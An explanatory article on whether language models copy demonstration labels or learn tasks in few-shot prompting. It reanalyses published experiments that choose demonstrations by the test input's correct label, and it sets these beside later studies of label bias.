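# Testing whether a language model copies demonstration labels or learns the task from the examples

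## What are demonstrations, and what counts as copying a label or learning a task?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It receives some text, called a prompt, and writes what comes next. It can do many different tasks this way. For example, if the prompt contains a few film reviews, each followed by a verdict, and then a review without one, the model will usually supply the missing verdict. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model does the task from examples or instructions in the prompt, and its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change.

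Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced the method on a large scale with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They left open whether the model picks up a new task on the spot or only recognises one from its training, and they meant their terms, including "learning", to cover both. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term more narrowly, for cases in which the model appears to learn something new. A third possibility is that the model repeats a label it has just seen.

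### A prompt and its parts

Here is an invented prompt of the usual kind:

```
Review: A warm, funny film with a terrific cast.   Sentiment: positive
Review: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat.    Sentiment: negative
Review: I loved every minute of it.                Sentiment: positive
Review: Beautifully shot, and moving to the end.   Sentiment: positive
Review: A funny film with a warm heart and a fine cast.   Sentiment:
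```

Each of the first four lines is a demonstration, which is an input (the review) paired with its label. The fifth review is the test input, which the model must label. Its gold label, the correct label according to the dataset, is "positive". The label space is the set of permitted labels, here "positive" and "negative". The prompt doesn't state the label space explicitly, so the model has to infer it from the demonstrations.

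Without the four demonstrations, the prompt would be zero-shot and would normally include an instruction instead, such as to say whether the review is positive or negative. A prompt with a few demonstrations is few-shot. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100, as many as fit in GPT-3's context window.

Demonstrations come from a pool of labelled examples, usually the part of a dataset set aside for training. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work that ranks the choice of demonstrations as the most critical influence on how well the method performs. Brown and colleagues drew theirs at random for each test input. The main alternative is retrieval, in which a second program measures how closely each candidate resembles the test input and puts the closest ones in the prompt. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) measured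 resemblance by comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a sentence means. In the prompt above, the first demonstration looks like a retrieved one and the other three could be random.

A base model is trained only to predict text, and it treats the prompt as a document to continue. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that such a model can have trouble inferring the intended task from a short prompt alone, and that solved examples remove the ambiguity. An instruction-tuned model, which is further trained to follow requests, can often do the task from an instruction alone, but it is also more likely to reply in its own words.

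### Four rules for reaching an answer

A prompt contains demonstrations (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ), where each xᵢ is an input and yᵢ is its label, and a test input x. At least four simple rules turn such a prompt into an answer.

Majority-label copying returns the most frequent label among the demonstrations, regardless of the test input. In the example, it returns "positive" because three of the four demonstrations have that label.

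Nearest-label copying returns the label yⱼ of the demonstration whose input xⱼ is most similar to the test input x, as measured by s(xⱼ, x). The first review shares "warm", "funny", "film" and "cast" with the test input, so the answer is again "positive". The idea comes from the copying effect, Lyu and colleagues' hypothesis that a model's answer is heavily biased towards the labels of demonstrations very similar to the test input.

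Under task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations only to identify a task it already knows from training, then applies what it knows. The term comes from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, who also gave it a formal condition:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The left side is the probability of an answer given the demonstrations as input-label pairs. The right side is its probability given the same inputs and labels listed separately, with no record of which label belonged to which input. If the two sides are equal, the pairing doesn't affect that probability. Film reviews and a separate list of the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, and a model that learned sentiment in training will answer "positive" for a favorable review.

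In task learning, the model infers a rule f that links inputs to labels from the demonstrations, then answers f(x). Here the obvious rule is that praise gets "positive" and complaint gets "negative", which again gives "positive". But "negative if the review mentions jokes" fits all four demonstrations equally well, so a learner also needs some preference among rules. Task learning is distinct because it depends on which label is paired with which input, and because in principle it works for a task that appeared nowhere in training.

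So all four rules answer "positive", the gold label is "positive", and a grader would mark every one of them correct.

The rules are idealisations, and a real model may follow a mixture of them. Pan and colleagues hold that task recognition and task learning operate together whenever the demonstrations have correct labels. They concede that the two are not sharply separated, since a model that seems to learn a new mapping may be relating it to concepts from its training, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) treats the presence of similar examples and the ability to recognise the task as independent factors, and reports that adding similar examples did not change whether models recognised the task.

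Researchers also disagree about what counts as "learning". *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that random labels in the demonstrations did little harm to accuracy, and it distinguishes a strict sense of learning from a broad one. In the strict sense, a model learns if it captures the link between inputs and labels in the demonstrations. In the broad sense, it also learns if it adapts to the type of input, the label space and the format, and so answers more accurately. Task learning as defined above is learning in the strict sense, since the broad sense would also include a model that only recognises the task.

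### Why accuracy does not separate them

One prompt proves little, but accuracy over a whole test set can rule out some explanations. If two labels are equally common among the test inputs and the demonstrations are chosen at random, the label counts in the prompt carry no information about the test input, so majority-label copying is right half the time. A model that scores 90% must be doing something else on most inputs, though it may still be copying on the hard ones. Nearest-label copying is harder to rule out, because the closest demonstration may well belong to the right class even when demonstrations are chosen at random.

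Retrieval makes the problem much worse because the copied labels are then often correct. Suppose that each of five retrieved demonstrations has an 80% chance of carrying the test input's gold label, independently of the others. Copying the nearest demonstration's label then scores 80%. Copying the majority label scores 94%, since it fails only when three or more of the five labels are wrong. Majority-label copying doesn't use the test input at all, because the retrieval program has already done the classifying. The 80% is an assumption, but Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, observed that the majority label among retrieved demonstrations often matches the gold label.

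Some researchers use each label equally often in the demonstrations, which leaves the model no majority label to copy. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, balances its demonstrations wherever it can so that label frequency cannot explain a gain. The model could still copy the nearest label or rely on what it knew beforehand.

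A more general remedy is to change the prompt so that at least two of the rules give different answers, and then see which answer the model gives. As *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains, reusing a similar example and combining information from across the prompt lead to the same output in ordinary evaluations, so a correct answer shows that the context was useful but not how the model used it. Every diagnostic for copying works by making the rules give different answers, including the experiments of Long and colleagues that choose demonstrations by the test input's gold label. Three edits to the film prompt illustrate the method.

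| Prompt | Majority-label copying | Nearest-label copying | Task recognition | Task learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| Third and fourth demonstrations replaced by bad reviews labelled "negative" | negative | positive | positive | positive |
| Test input changed to "The trailer promised a warm, funny film with a terrific cast. It lied." | positive | positive | negative | negative |
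| Labels swapped in all four demonstrations | negative | negative | positive | negative |

With only two labels, the four rules cannot all give different answers to one prompt. Each edit splits them into two groups, and the rules within a group give the same answer. Swapping the labels separates task learning from task recognition, but leaves task learning in the same group as both kinds of copying. A model that answers "negative" after the swap has followed the demonstrations in some way, but may not have learned anything from them. It takes all three edits to tell all four rules apart. The third row also depends on how one measures similarity. A retrieval program that gives meaning more weight than wording might pick the second demonstration as the nearest, and then nearest-label copying would answer "negative" too.

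### What a few-shot score is taken to mean

The distinction affects how to interpret few-shot scores. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) describes few-shot prompting as an integral part of how developers evaluate language models. A good score is evidence that a model can take on a new task from a few examples only if the score comes from task learning. If it comes from task recognition, it measures what the model had already learned in training. If it comes from copying, it partly reflects the choice of demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded from their results that in-context learning may fail on a task whose link between inputs and labels the model has not already captured.

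GPT-3's original scores leave much room for interpretation. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no demonstrations and 71.2% with many. The improvement can hardly be new knowledge, because solved trivia questions rarely contain the answer to the next one. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 72.5% with one, but rose to 86.4% in the few-shot setting. Brown and colleagues explain that the few-shot examples let the model infer that the answer should be exactly one word. It would be odd to say that the demonstrations in these two tests taught the model trivia or English, even though they improved its few-shot scores. For other tasks, such as unscrambling words or using invented ones, Brown and colleagues thought it much more likely that the model learned from scratch.

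### Two ways of scoring an answer

Any of these tests also needs a way to decide what the model answered. This is hard because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two wordings agree are the models being evaluated (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*). Evaluators mostly avoid this problem by restricting the possible answers.

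One method compares the probabilities of the permitted labels. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so the evaluator looks up the probability of each label and takes the highest:

answer = the y in the label space with the largest P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

The model cannot give an invalid answer under this method. If it puts 2% on "positive", 1% on "negative" and 97% on other words, its answer is "positive". Evaluators often adjust the raw probabilities, because longer labels tend to have lower ones and some labels are likely after almost any text. For a few datasets, Brown and colleagues divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:". This correction removes a preference the model has in every context, but not one created by the demonstrations, which is the kind that matters for copying.

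Such choices can decide the outcome. Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models under two defensible setups, both with five demonstrations, and the second ranking largely reversed the first. The setups differed in five ways, including how the question presented its options and how the researchers normalised the probabilities, so we cannot attribute the reversal to any single choice.

The other method is to let the model write freely and then score the text. It is often the only one available because, as Biderman and colleagues note, many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities. But an answer can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement. Long and colleagues sort outputs into three groups: those outside the label space, such as "Neutral" in reply to the film prompt; those with the right meaning in a form the scoring program may not recognise, such as "Favourable";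 and recognised labels. Only outputs in the third group can count as correct.

A model might judge 90% of reviews correctly but give its answer in a recognised form only 70% of the time. If the two are independent, it scores 63%. Demonstrations that bring every answer into the recognised form would raise the score to 90%, even though the model judges reviews no better than before. Across nine classification datasets, with randomly chosen demonstrations, Long and colleagues attributed a large part of the few-shot gain to this kind of improvement in answer format.

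The two methods can disagree about the same model on the same question. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable first token (a word or piece of a word) with the answer that instruction-tuned models went on to write. For Llama2-7b-Chat, a small chat model of the time, the two differed in 66.2% of cases on opinion questions under the loosest instruction. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", C was the most probable first token for the larger Llama2-70b-Chat about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under a strict instruction without the sample. The written answers were spread much more evenly. A researcher who looked only at first tokens would therefore have reported much more copying than one who read the written answers.

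Ranking a right answer first is also easier than producing it. Yang and colleagues tracked OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published training snapshots, on a task with invented word endings. The model picked the correct form from four candidates more often than chance after about 1.5 trillion training tokens. It did not write the correct form without candidates until about 3.6 trillion.

Probabilities are a more sensitive measure than accuracy. Kossen and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its labels could shift considerably while its accuracy barely changed, so a test that records only right and wrong answers may miss an effect of the demonstrations.

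In experiments on copying, the scoring method determines what an error can mean. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tests base models and counts an item about a dog as correct when P(dog) exceeds P(cat), so an error means that the model gave the wrong label a higher probability than the right one. Long and colleagues score the text that instruction-tuned models generate, so an error may instead mean that the model wrote something outside the label space, or gave the right answer in words the scoring program did not recognise.

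## What happens when demonstrations are chosen by the test input's correct label?

An experimenter who knows that the correct label for the film prompt's test review is "positive" can fill the prompt with five positive reviews or five negative ones, all correctly labelled. A model that copies either the majority label or the nearest one will answer "positive" to the first prompt and "negative" to the second. A model that relies on what it learned about sentiment in training will answer "positive" to both.

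Long and colleagues made this comparison to find out why retrieved demonstrations work better than random ones. Retrieved demonstrations often have the test input's correct label, so the models might just have been copying it.

### Six ways to choose five demonstrations

For each test input, Long and colleagues looked up the gold label and then drew five demonstrations from the training set. Each of their six methods combined a rule about which classes the demonstrations could come from with either random or similarity-based selection.

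| Classes allowed | Picked at random | Picked by similarity to the test input |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | Random | Retrieval |
| The gold class only (same-class) | Homo-Random | Homo-Retrieval |
| Every class except the gold one (other-class) | Hetero-Random | Hetero-Retrieval |

Every demonstration keeps its own correct label, so even the Hetero prompts contain no deliberately mislabelled examples. The four conditions that use the gold label are only diagnostic, because they require knowing the test input's correct answer in advance. The researchers measured similarity with SimCSE, a program that turns sentences into embeddings, and chose the five training inputs closest to the test input.

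They tested four instruction-tuned models from 2023, all far behind current ones: gpt-3.5-turbo (which they call ChatGPT), gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-chat. They call gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct GPT-3, but GPT-3.5 Instruct is a clearer name because the model is newer than the GPT-3 of 2020.

The nine datasets cover five kinds of task. In SST-2, the task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence from a film review. In RTE and WNLI, it is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in MRPC and Medical Question Pairs, whether two sentences mean the same. In Tweet Hate and Hate Speech 18, it is to judge whether a text is hate speech. These seven datasets have two labels each. AG News has news stories to be sorted into four topics, and TREC has questions to be sorted into six types. Llama 2 refused to give meaningful answers on the two hate speech datasets,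 so its averages cover only the other seven.

On a two-label dataset, all five demonstrations in a same-class or other-class prompt carry one label, and the other label never appears. On AG News and TREC, which have more than two labels, an other-class prompt can include several labels, all of them wrong for the test input. The instructions, which were as short as "Please perform Hate Speech Detection task", did not list the permitted labels.

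The results are also somewhat noisy, so differences of a point or two mean little. The models sampled their answers at the default settings, so the same prompt could produce different answers on different runs. Long and colleagues averaged the Random condition over five draws of demonstrations, but the published gains for Homo-Random and Hetero-Random all correspond to whole numbers of test inputs, which suggests a single draw for each.

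### What a pure copier would score

A model that always copied a label from the prompt would score 100% with same-class demonstrations, because every label in the prompt is correct for the test input, and 0% with other-class demonstrations. The scores would be the same whether it copied the majority label, the nearest label or a random one, so the test cannot distinguish these strategies. A model that ignored the demonstrated labels would score the same in both conditions.

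Real models fall somewhere between, and a simple calculation gives the gap between the two scores a meaning. Suppose a model copies on a share c of the inputs and answers the rest by its own judgement, with accuracy a. Then:

same-class accuracy = c + (1 − c)a

other-class accuracy = (1 − c)a

The difference between the two accuracies is c, the fraction of inputs on which the model copies. A model that copied on 30% of inputs and was right on 80% of the others would score 86% with same-class demonstrations and 56% with other-class ones, a gap of 30 points. This calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate under both kinds of prompt when it doesn't copy, and that only copying causes the gap. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. The gap can also be negative. On a two-label task, a model that always gave the label missing from the prompt would score 0% with same-class demonstrations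 and 100% with other-class ones.

Long and colleagues report how much each condition raised or lowered accuracy relative to zero-shot prompting. Adding these changes to the mean zero-shot accuracies gives the following percentages, with each change in brackets.

| Model | Zero-shot | Random | Same-class, random | Other-class, random | Retrieved | Same-class, retrieved | Other-class, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
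| ChatGPT | 54.5 | 73.7 (+19.3) | 68.2 (+13.7) | 46.1 (−8.4) | 76.4 (+22.0) | 71.9 (+17.4) | 37.0 (−17.5) |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 58.9 | 72.9 (+14.0) | 65.0 (+6.1) | 69.7 (+10.8) | 75.6 (+16.7) | 69.2 (+10.3) | 63.4 (+4.5) |
| Mistral | 64.0 | 72.9 (+8.9) | 73.9 (+9.9) | 56.9 (−7.1) | 79.4 (+15.4) | 83.4 (+19.4) | 51.5 (−12.5) |
| Llama 2 | 57.1 | 74.1 (+17.0) | 75.5 (+18.4) | 47.8 (−9.2) | 75.4 (+18.3) | 84.2 (+27.2) | 41.8 (−15.3) |
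| Pure copier | – | varies | 100 | 0 | varies | 100 | 0 |

Mistral's last figure is based partly on a doubtful entry for RTE. The published gain is +12.27 points, but the other two measures published for that dataset both fell by 6.14 points, so the gain is probably missing a minus sign. With the sign restored, Mistral's mean accuracy in that condition would be 48.7%.

None of the four models comes close to the 100% and 0% that pure copying would produce. Llama 2 comes closest, with 84% and 42% when the demonstrations are similar to the test input. This 42-point gap would mean that it copies on 42% of inputs and is 73% accurate on the rest. That is plausible, since it scored 75% with ordinary retrieved demonstrations.

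ChatGPT did worse with random same-class demonstrations (68%) than with ordinary random ones (74%). Copying cannot explain the drop, because every label in the same-class prompts was the right answer.

The results for GPT-3.5 Instruct are even stranger. With random demonstrations, it scored about 65% when every label in the prompt was right and about 70% when every label was wrong. On six of the nine datasets, it did better with other-class demonstrations than with same-class ones. Its score rose from 46.6% with same-class demonstrations to 70.9% with other-class ones on Tweet Hate, and from 60.5% to 82.6% on MRPC. One possible explanation is contrast, since a harmless tweet may be easier to recognize as harmless after five examples of hate speech, but Long and colleagues did not test this.

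Base models can behave much more like copiers. Liu found that accuracy fell to 12% or less when all the demonstrations shared one label.

### Splitting the gain into three parts

Long and colleagues separate wrong labels from unusable answers with the three groups of outputs described earlier. Call them S (outside the label space), F (inside it, but in an unrecognised form) and V (a recognised label). They then compare the group of each answer without demonstrations and with them. For N test inputs:

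label space = (right[S→V] − right[V→S]) / N

label format = (right[F→V] − right[V→F]) / N

discrimination = (wrong-to-right − right-to-wrong) / N

right[S→V] is the number of inputs whose answer changed from S to V and was then correct, and right[V→S] is the number whose answer was correct before it changed from V to S. Discrimination includes only inputs that received a recognised label both times. Only recognised labels can be correct, so the three parts should add up to the total change in accuracy.

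For example, suppose a model labels 100 reviews. Without demonstrations, it gives 80 recognised labels, 12 answers outside the label space and 8 in an unrecognised form. Of the 80 recognised labels, 60 are correct, so its accuracy is 60%. With demonstrations, all 12 outside answers become recognised labels, 8 of them correct, and so do the 8 badly formed answers, 6 of them correct. Of the 80 labels that were already recognised, 2 correct ones now fall outside the label space, 7 change from wrong to right and 5 change from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 14 points to 74%, with 6 points from label space (8 − 2), 6 from label format and 2 from discrimination (7 − 5).

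The 2 points of discrimination come from 12 changed answers, and ChatGPT's answers on real data also changed in both directions. Among the inputs to which it gave a recognised label both times, random demonstrations changed 13.1% of its answers from wrong to right and 10.4% from right to wrong. Retrieved demonstrations changed 15.7% and 10.1%, respectively.

Discrimination misses some label copying. If a model gave no recognised label without demonstrations and then copied a correct one from the prompt, the improvement would count as label space or label format. We can still calculate the discrimination of a model that only copies labels. Let a be the zero-shot accuracy and v the share of zero-shot answers that are recognised labels. Same-class demonstrations would correct every wrong label, giving a discrimination of v − a. Other-class demonstrations would change every correct label to a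 wrong one, giving a discrimination of −a. With ChatGPT's averages, discrimination would be +25 points with same-class demonstrations and −54 with other-class ones.

The next table shows the measured discrimination and the change in the share of answers that were recognised labels, both in percentage points relative to zero-shot.

| Model | Random | Same-class, random | Other-class, random | Retrieved | Same-class, retrieved | Other-class, retrieved |
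|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.9 / +18.7 | −0.5 / +16.6 | +1.0 / −15.1 | +4.2 / +19.1 | +4.9 / +17.3 | −5.3 / −11.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | +0.4 / +15.4 | −1.4 / +11.7 | +3.6 / +6.3 | +4.1 / +15.6 | +2.6 / +12.6 | −1.6 / +4.1 |
| Mistral | −1.8 / +13.8 | +1.4 / +7.7 | −3.7 / +0.5 | +2.1 / +15.3 | +7.0 / +11.8 | −9.8 / −0.6 |
| Llama 2 | +0.1 / +20.4 | +1.5 / +18.2 | −11.1 / +13.0 | +0.6 / +20.6 | +5.7 / +19.7 | −16.5 / +11.3 |

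Even the largest discrimination figure, Llama 2's −16.5, is less than a third of the −57 that complete copying would produce.

The published parts do not add up exactly to the reported gain. For ChatGPT with random demonstrations, they sum to 14.9 points, but the gain is 19.3. Most of the difference comes from the two paraphrase datasets, where 13 and 18 points are missing. This is another reason not to read much into small differences in discrimination.

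### Wrong labels and unusable answers

ChatGPT's accuracy was 28 points lower with random other-class demonstrations than with ordinary random ones. The share of its answers that were recognised labels also fell, from about 98% to 64%. Its discrimination did not fall, and was +1.03 with the other-class demonstrations and +0.91 with the ordinary ones. It should have fallen sharply if ChatGPT had been following the wrong labels.

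Other-class demonstrations did the most harm on two-label datasets. On Tweet Hate, ChatGPT gave a recognised label for 89% of tweets with no demonstrations, but for only 25% with other-class demonstrations. A model shown five examples labelled "hate" has to produce "non-hate" without having seen that term in the prompt. Long and colleagues also attribute the drop to the missing gold label, which leaves the model uncertain which word to use. On AG News and TREC, where other-class prompts can show several labels, the share of recognised answers rose by 21 and 27 points.

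Listing the permitted labels in the instruction would probably have prevented much of this. In a separate experiment, Long and colleagues added such a list to a prompt that had no demonstrations. ChatGPT then gave a recognised label 99% of the time, and its accuracy rose to 73.6%, about the same as with five random demonstrations and no list. They report the six conditions only for prompts without the list, so the missing guidance on wording affects every comparison between same-class and other-class demonstrations.

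There is a way to set this problem aside. A copied label is always one the scoring program recognises, and with other-class demonstrations it is always wrong. The share of answers that are recognised but wrong is therefore an upper limit on copying. It follows from the published accuracies and shares of recognised labels, so it doesn't depend on the three-part split and its missing points. The averages, in percent of all test inputs, are:

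| Model | Zero-shot | Same-class, random | Same-class, retrieved | Other-class, random | Other-class, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25 | 28 | 25 | 18 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 22 | 28 | 25 | 18 | 22 |
| Mistral | 17 | 15 | 9 | 25 | 29 |
| Llama 2 | 19 | 19 | 12 | 41 | 46 |
| Pure copier | – | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

When the demonstrations were chosen at random from other classes, ChatGPT can have copied their labels on at most 18% of inputs. Some of those answers must be ordinary mistakes, because it gave wrong recognised labels more often with no demonstrations. On SST-2 the limit is 2%, because ChatGPT almost never gave the wrong sentiment label that all five demonstrations carried. It answered correctly 77% of the time, using a label that none of the demonstrations had, and most of its other answers were unusable. Estimating copying from the gap between same-class and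 other-class accuracies had given 22% of inputs, which is above the limit.

Llama 2 behaved differently. With random other-class demonstrations, it gave a wrong recognised label for 41% of inputs, compared with 19% zero-shot and 23% with ordinary random demonstrations. Something in those prompts moved it towards wrong labels, and its estimated 42% copying with retrieved demonstrations fits within the limit of 46%. Mistral falls between Llama 2 and the two OpenAI models. (If its RTE gain has lost a minus sign, its last figure should be 32 instead of 29.)

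The same-class columns show that the models don't always copy demonstration labels. When all five demonstrations carry the gold label, a wrong recognised answer is a label that none of them carries, so the model cannot have copied it. With random same-class demonstrations, ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 Instruct gave such an answer for about 28% of inputs. On Tweet Hate, which has two labels, the figure was 47% for both models.

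### Similar demonstrations from the wrong class

The strongest sign of label-following appears on AG News when the demonstrations from other classes resemble the test story. The table shows discrimination in points and accuracy in percent.

| Model | Discrimination, random other-class | Discrimination, retrieved other-class | Discrimination of a pure copier | Accuracy, random to retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
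| ChatGPT | −7.7 | −31.4 | −62.9 | 69.3 → 37.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | −0.2 | −20.2 | −65.3 | 79.0 → 54.2 |
| Mistral | −2.2 | −17.0 | −76.4 | 76.5 → 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | −4.2 | −33.2 | −65.7 | 63.8 → 28.6 |

All four models lost at least 19 points of accuracy when the wrong-class stories were similar to the test story instead of random. The share of recognised labels changed by less than two points, so accuracy fell because the models gave wrong labels, not because they worded labels in unrecognisable ways. For ChatGPT and Llama 2, the loss in discrimination is about half what complete copying would produce, and with 1,000 test stories it is far too large to be noise.

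But on this dataset, retrieving similar stories can also change the mix of labels. Five random stories from three wrong topics will usually have several different labels, whereas five similar ones may all come from the same neighbouring topic. The models may have followed the label of the most similar story, the majority label, or both. The topics also overlap. A story about Google's share sale could fit either business or science and technology, so a model could reasonably choose "business" after seeing several similar stories with that label.

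The two-label datasets avoid this problem because all five demonstrations carry the same wrong label in both other-class conditions. Copying the majority label would therefore produce no change when similar inputs replace random ones. But Mistral's discrimination on Tweet Hate fell from −3.5 to −23.0, and its accuracy fell from 27% to 12%, so the similarity of the inputs must have caused the drops. ChatGPT showed no similar drop, and its discrimination moved by less than three points on six of the seven two-label datasets.

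The exception is WNLI, where it fell by 27 points, or 19 of only 71 test inputs. Each dataset counts equally in the averages, so those 19 sentence pairs account for almost half of the fall in ChatGPT's mean discrimination between the two other-class conditions. AG News accounts for most of the rest. Because the effect is concentrated in these two datasets, the averages are not good evidence that similar wrong-class examples mislead ChatGPT in general.

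### How far the results support Long and colleagues' reading

Long and colleagues conclude that retrieval works because it finds demonstrations that are likely to carry the test input's correct label, which the model then follows. They connect this to the copying effect that Lyu and colleagues proposed, but study it using the majority label rather than false labels. They add that demonstrations from a single class give the model less guidance on which labels exist and how to write them, so the best set is similar to the test input but still varied.

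Their account fits Mistral and Llama 2 well. If retrieval works because models follow the labels, then replacing the few retrieved demonstrations from wrong classes with ones from the right class should help further. This replacement raised Mistral's accuracy by 4 points and Llama 2's by 9, and the discrimination of both by about 5. It lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by about 5 points and GPT-3.5 Instruct's by 6. Some of that loss comes from the wording problem, since the share of recognised labels fell in both. But ChatGPT's discrimination rose by less than a point, and GPT-3.5 Instruct's fell.

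The claim that other-class demonstrations significantly harm performance also needs a qualification. GPT-3.5 Instruct gained 10.8 points over zero-shot with random other-class demonstrations, even though none of them had the test input's correct label. Its discrimination was also higher than with ordinary random demonstrations (+3.6 against +0.4).

Another difficulty, for all four models, is that same-class and other-class prompts contain different texts as well as different labels. Five enthusiastic reviews differ from five hostile ones in vocabulary and tone, and either could affect the answer even without labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, an experimenter has to keep the texts fixed and change only the labels.

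### Evidence from later models

No published study appears to have repeated the six conditions on models released in 2025 or 2026. Several recent studies vary the labels in the prompt, but none chooses demonstrations by the test input's correct label, and most test models from 2024.

The closest study is *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), which tested how models sort political texts into categories. They used Llama-3.3-70B and the same version of Mistral-7B that Long and colleagues tested. Their three datasets contain news reports of protests in the United States (CCC), reports of political violence in Pakistan (BFRS) and sentences from party manifestos (Manifesto). For each test text, they retrieved between 8 and 20 similar examples. They compared the model's answer with a direct vote, which uses no language model and picks the most common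 label among the retrieved examples, just as a model would if it only copied the majority label.

The vote did almost as well as the models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Mistral scored 0.774 on the violence reports and the vote scored 0.760. On the manifesto sentences, Mistral scored 0.551 and the vote scored 0.515. Retrieval improved Mistral's scores over a prompt that contained only category definitions, and the vote achieved between 74% and 93% of that improvement on these two datasets. Llama-3.3-70B beat the vote by about 5 points on both, but not on the protest reports. Similar scores don't prove that a model was voting, since two methods can be right equally often on different texts. They do show that the retrieved labels alone are enough to get most of the gain.

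When all the retrieved examples happen to carry the same label, the prompt resembles a Homo-Retrieval prompt if the label is right and a Hetero-Retrieval prompt if it is wrong. Mishra and colleagues listed the categories in the prompt, which removes most of the wording problem. On the manifesto sentences, the unanimous label was right 93.8% of the time, but Mistral was right only 83.1% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 89.2%. Both models must sometimes have given a different answer when every example carried the correct label. On the protest reports, the unanimous label was wrong in about a fifth of the prompts, and both models scored 79.4%, the same as a program that always copied the label.

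Mishra and colleagues also swapped two of the labels, such as "protest" and "rally", while keeping the retrieved texts and their order fixed, which is not possible with the six conditions. They then took the test texts that the model had given one of these two labels before the swap and counted how often its answer changed to the other.

| Model and prompt | Manifesto | CCC | BFRS |
|---|---|---|---|
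| Mistral, demonstrations only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral, with category definitions | 26% | 44% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, demonstrations only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with category definitions | 9% | 20% | 79% |

Only the labels changed, so the demonstrated labels influenced both models. The larger, newer model followed them more often when the prompt contained nothing else. Definitions greatly reduced the effect on two datasets but only slightly on the third. Long and colleagues used prompts with very short instructions and no list of labels, so their results may show more dependence on demonstrated labels than a prompt that explains the task would produce.

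Larger commercial models respond to the mix of labels too. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled medical images and varied the share with a positive diagnosis. The models gave positive diagnoses more often as that share rose, and the relationship was nearly linear. It broke down in two cases, both on chest X-rays when every example was positive. Same-class and other-class prompts on a two-label task also always contain only one label. Claude declined to answer so often on the X-rays that Xu and colleagues excluded those results, so unusable answers complicate tests of newer models as well.

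The choice of label in the prompt may matter as much as how often that label appears. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) gave small instruction-tuned models a single demonstration of whether one sentence follows from another. For most of the models, accuracy depended significantly on the demonstration's label, and demonstrations labelled "entailment" worked best.

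In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) found a similar imbalance in a model that grades other models' answers. They showed Llama-3.1-8B four graded examples and then asked it to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. In one of the two datasets, the model accepted 86.0% of the answers when three of the four examples were acceptances and 58.0% when three were rejections. Human graders accepted 56.5%. The second dataset showed the same pattern. The size of the effect is uncertain because Ahmad and colleagues had only one set of examples for each imbalance, and the set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types.

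If other models are equally lopsided, Long and colleagues' averages would not show it. Their other-class score for Tweet Hate combines harmless tweets labelled after the model saw only "hate" demonstrations with hateful tweets labelled after it saw only "non-hate" ones. A strong pull from one label and none from the other would look the same in that score as a moderate pull from both.

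## What happens when one label fills every demonstration or is missing from all of them?

On a two-label task, a same-class or other-class prompt uses one label for every demonstration and leaves out the other. Well before anyone compared the two kinds of prompt, researchers had found that this alone can change a model's answers.

### Majority-label and recency bias

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and varied their order and how many were positive. The smallest version they tested, with 2.7 billion weights, tended to give whichever label was more common in the prompt, a tendency they called majority-label bias. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, and this recency bias could be the stronger of the two. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of its answers were "negative", although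 the test reviews were evenly split.

The same thing happened outside classification. When the task was to complete facts such as a person's place of birth, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, but only 24.7% of the correct answers did.

The simplest prompt filled by one label is a prompt with a single demonstration. On a task with 14 topics, the small GPT-3 scored 36.0% with no demonstrations and 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating the one label it had seen. But the largest GPT-3 scored 93.3% on film reviews after a single demonstration, although the correct label for about half of those reviews was missing from the prompt. Even if every error fell on that half, the model labelled about 87% of it correctly, so a model can give a label that is missing from the demonstrations.

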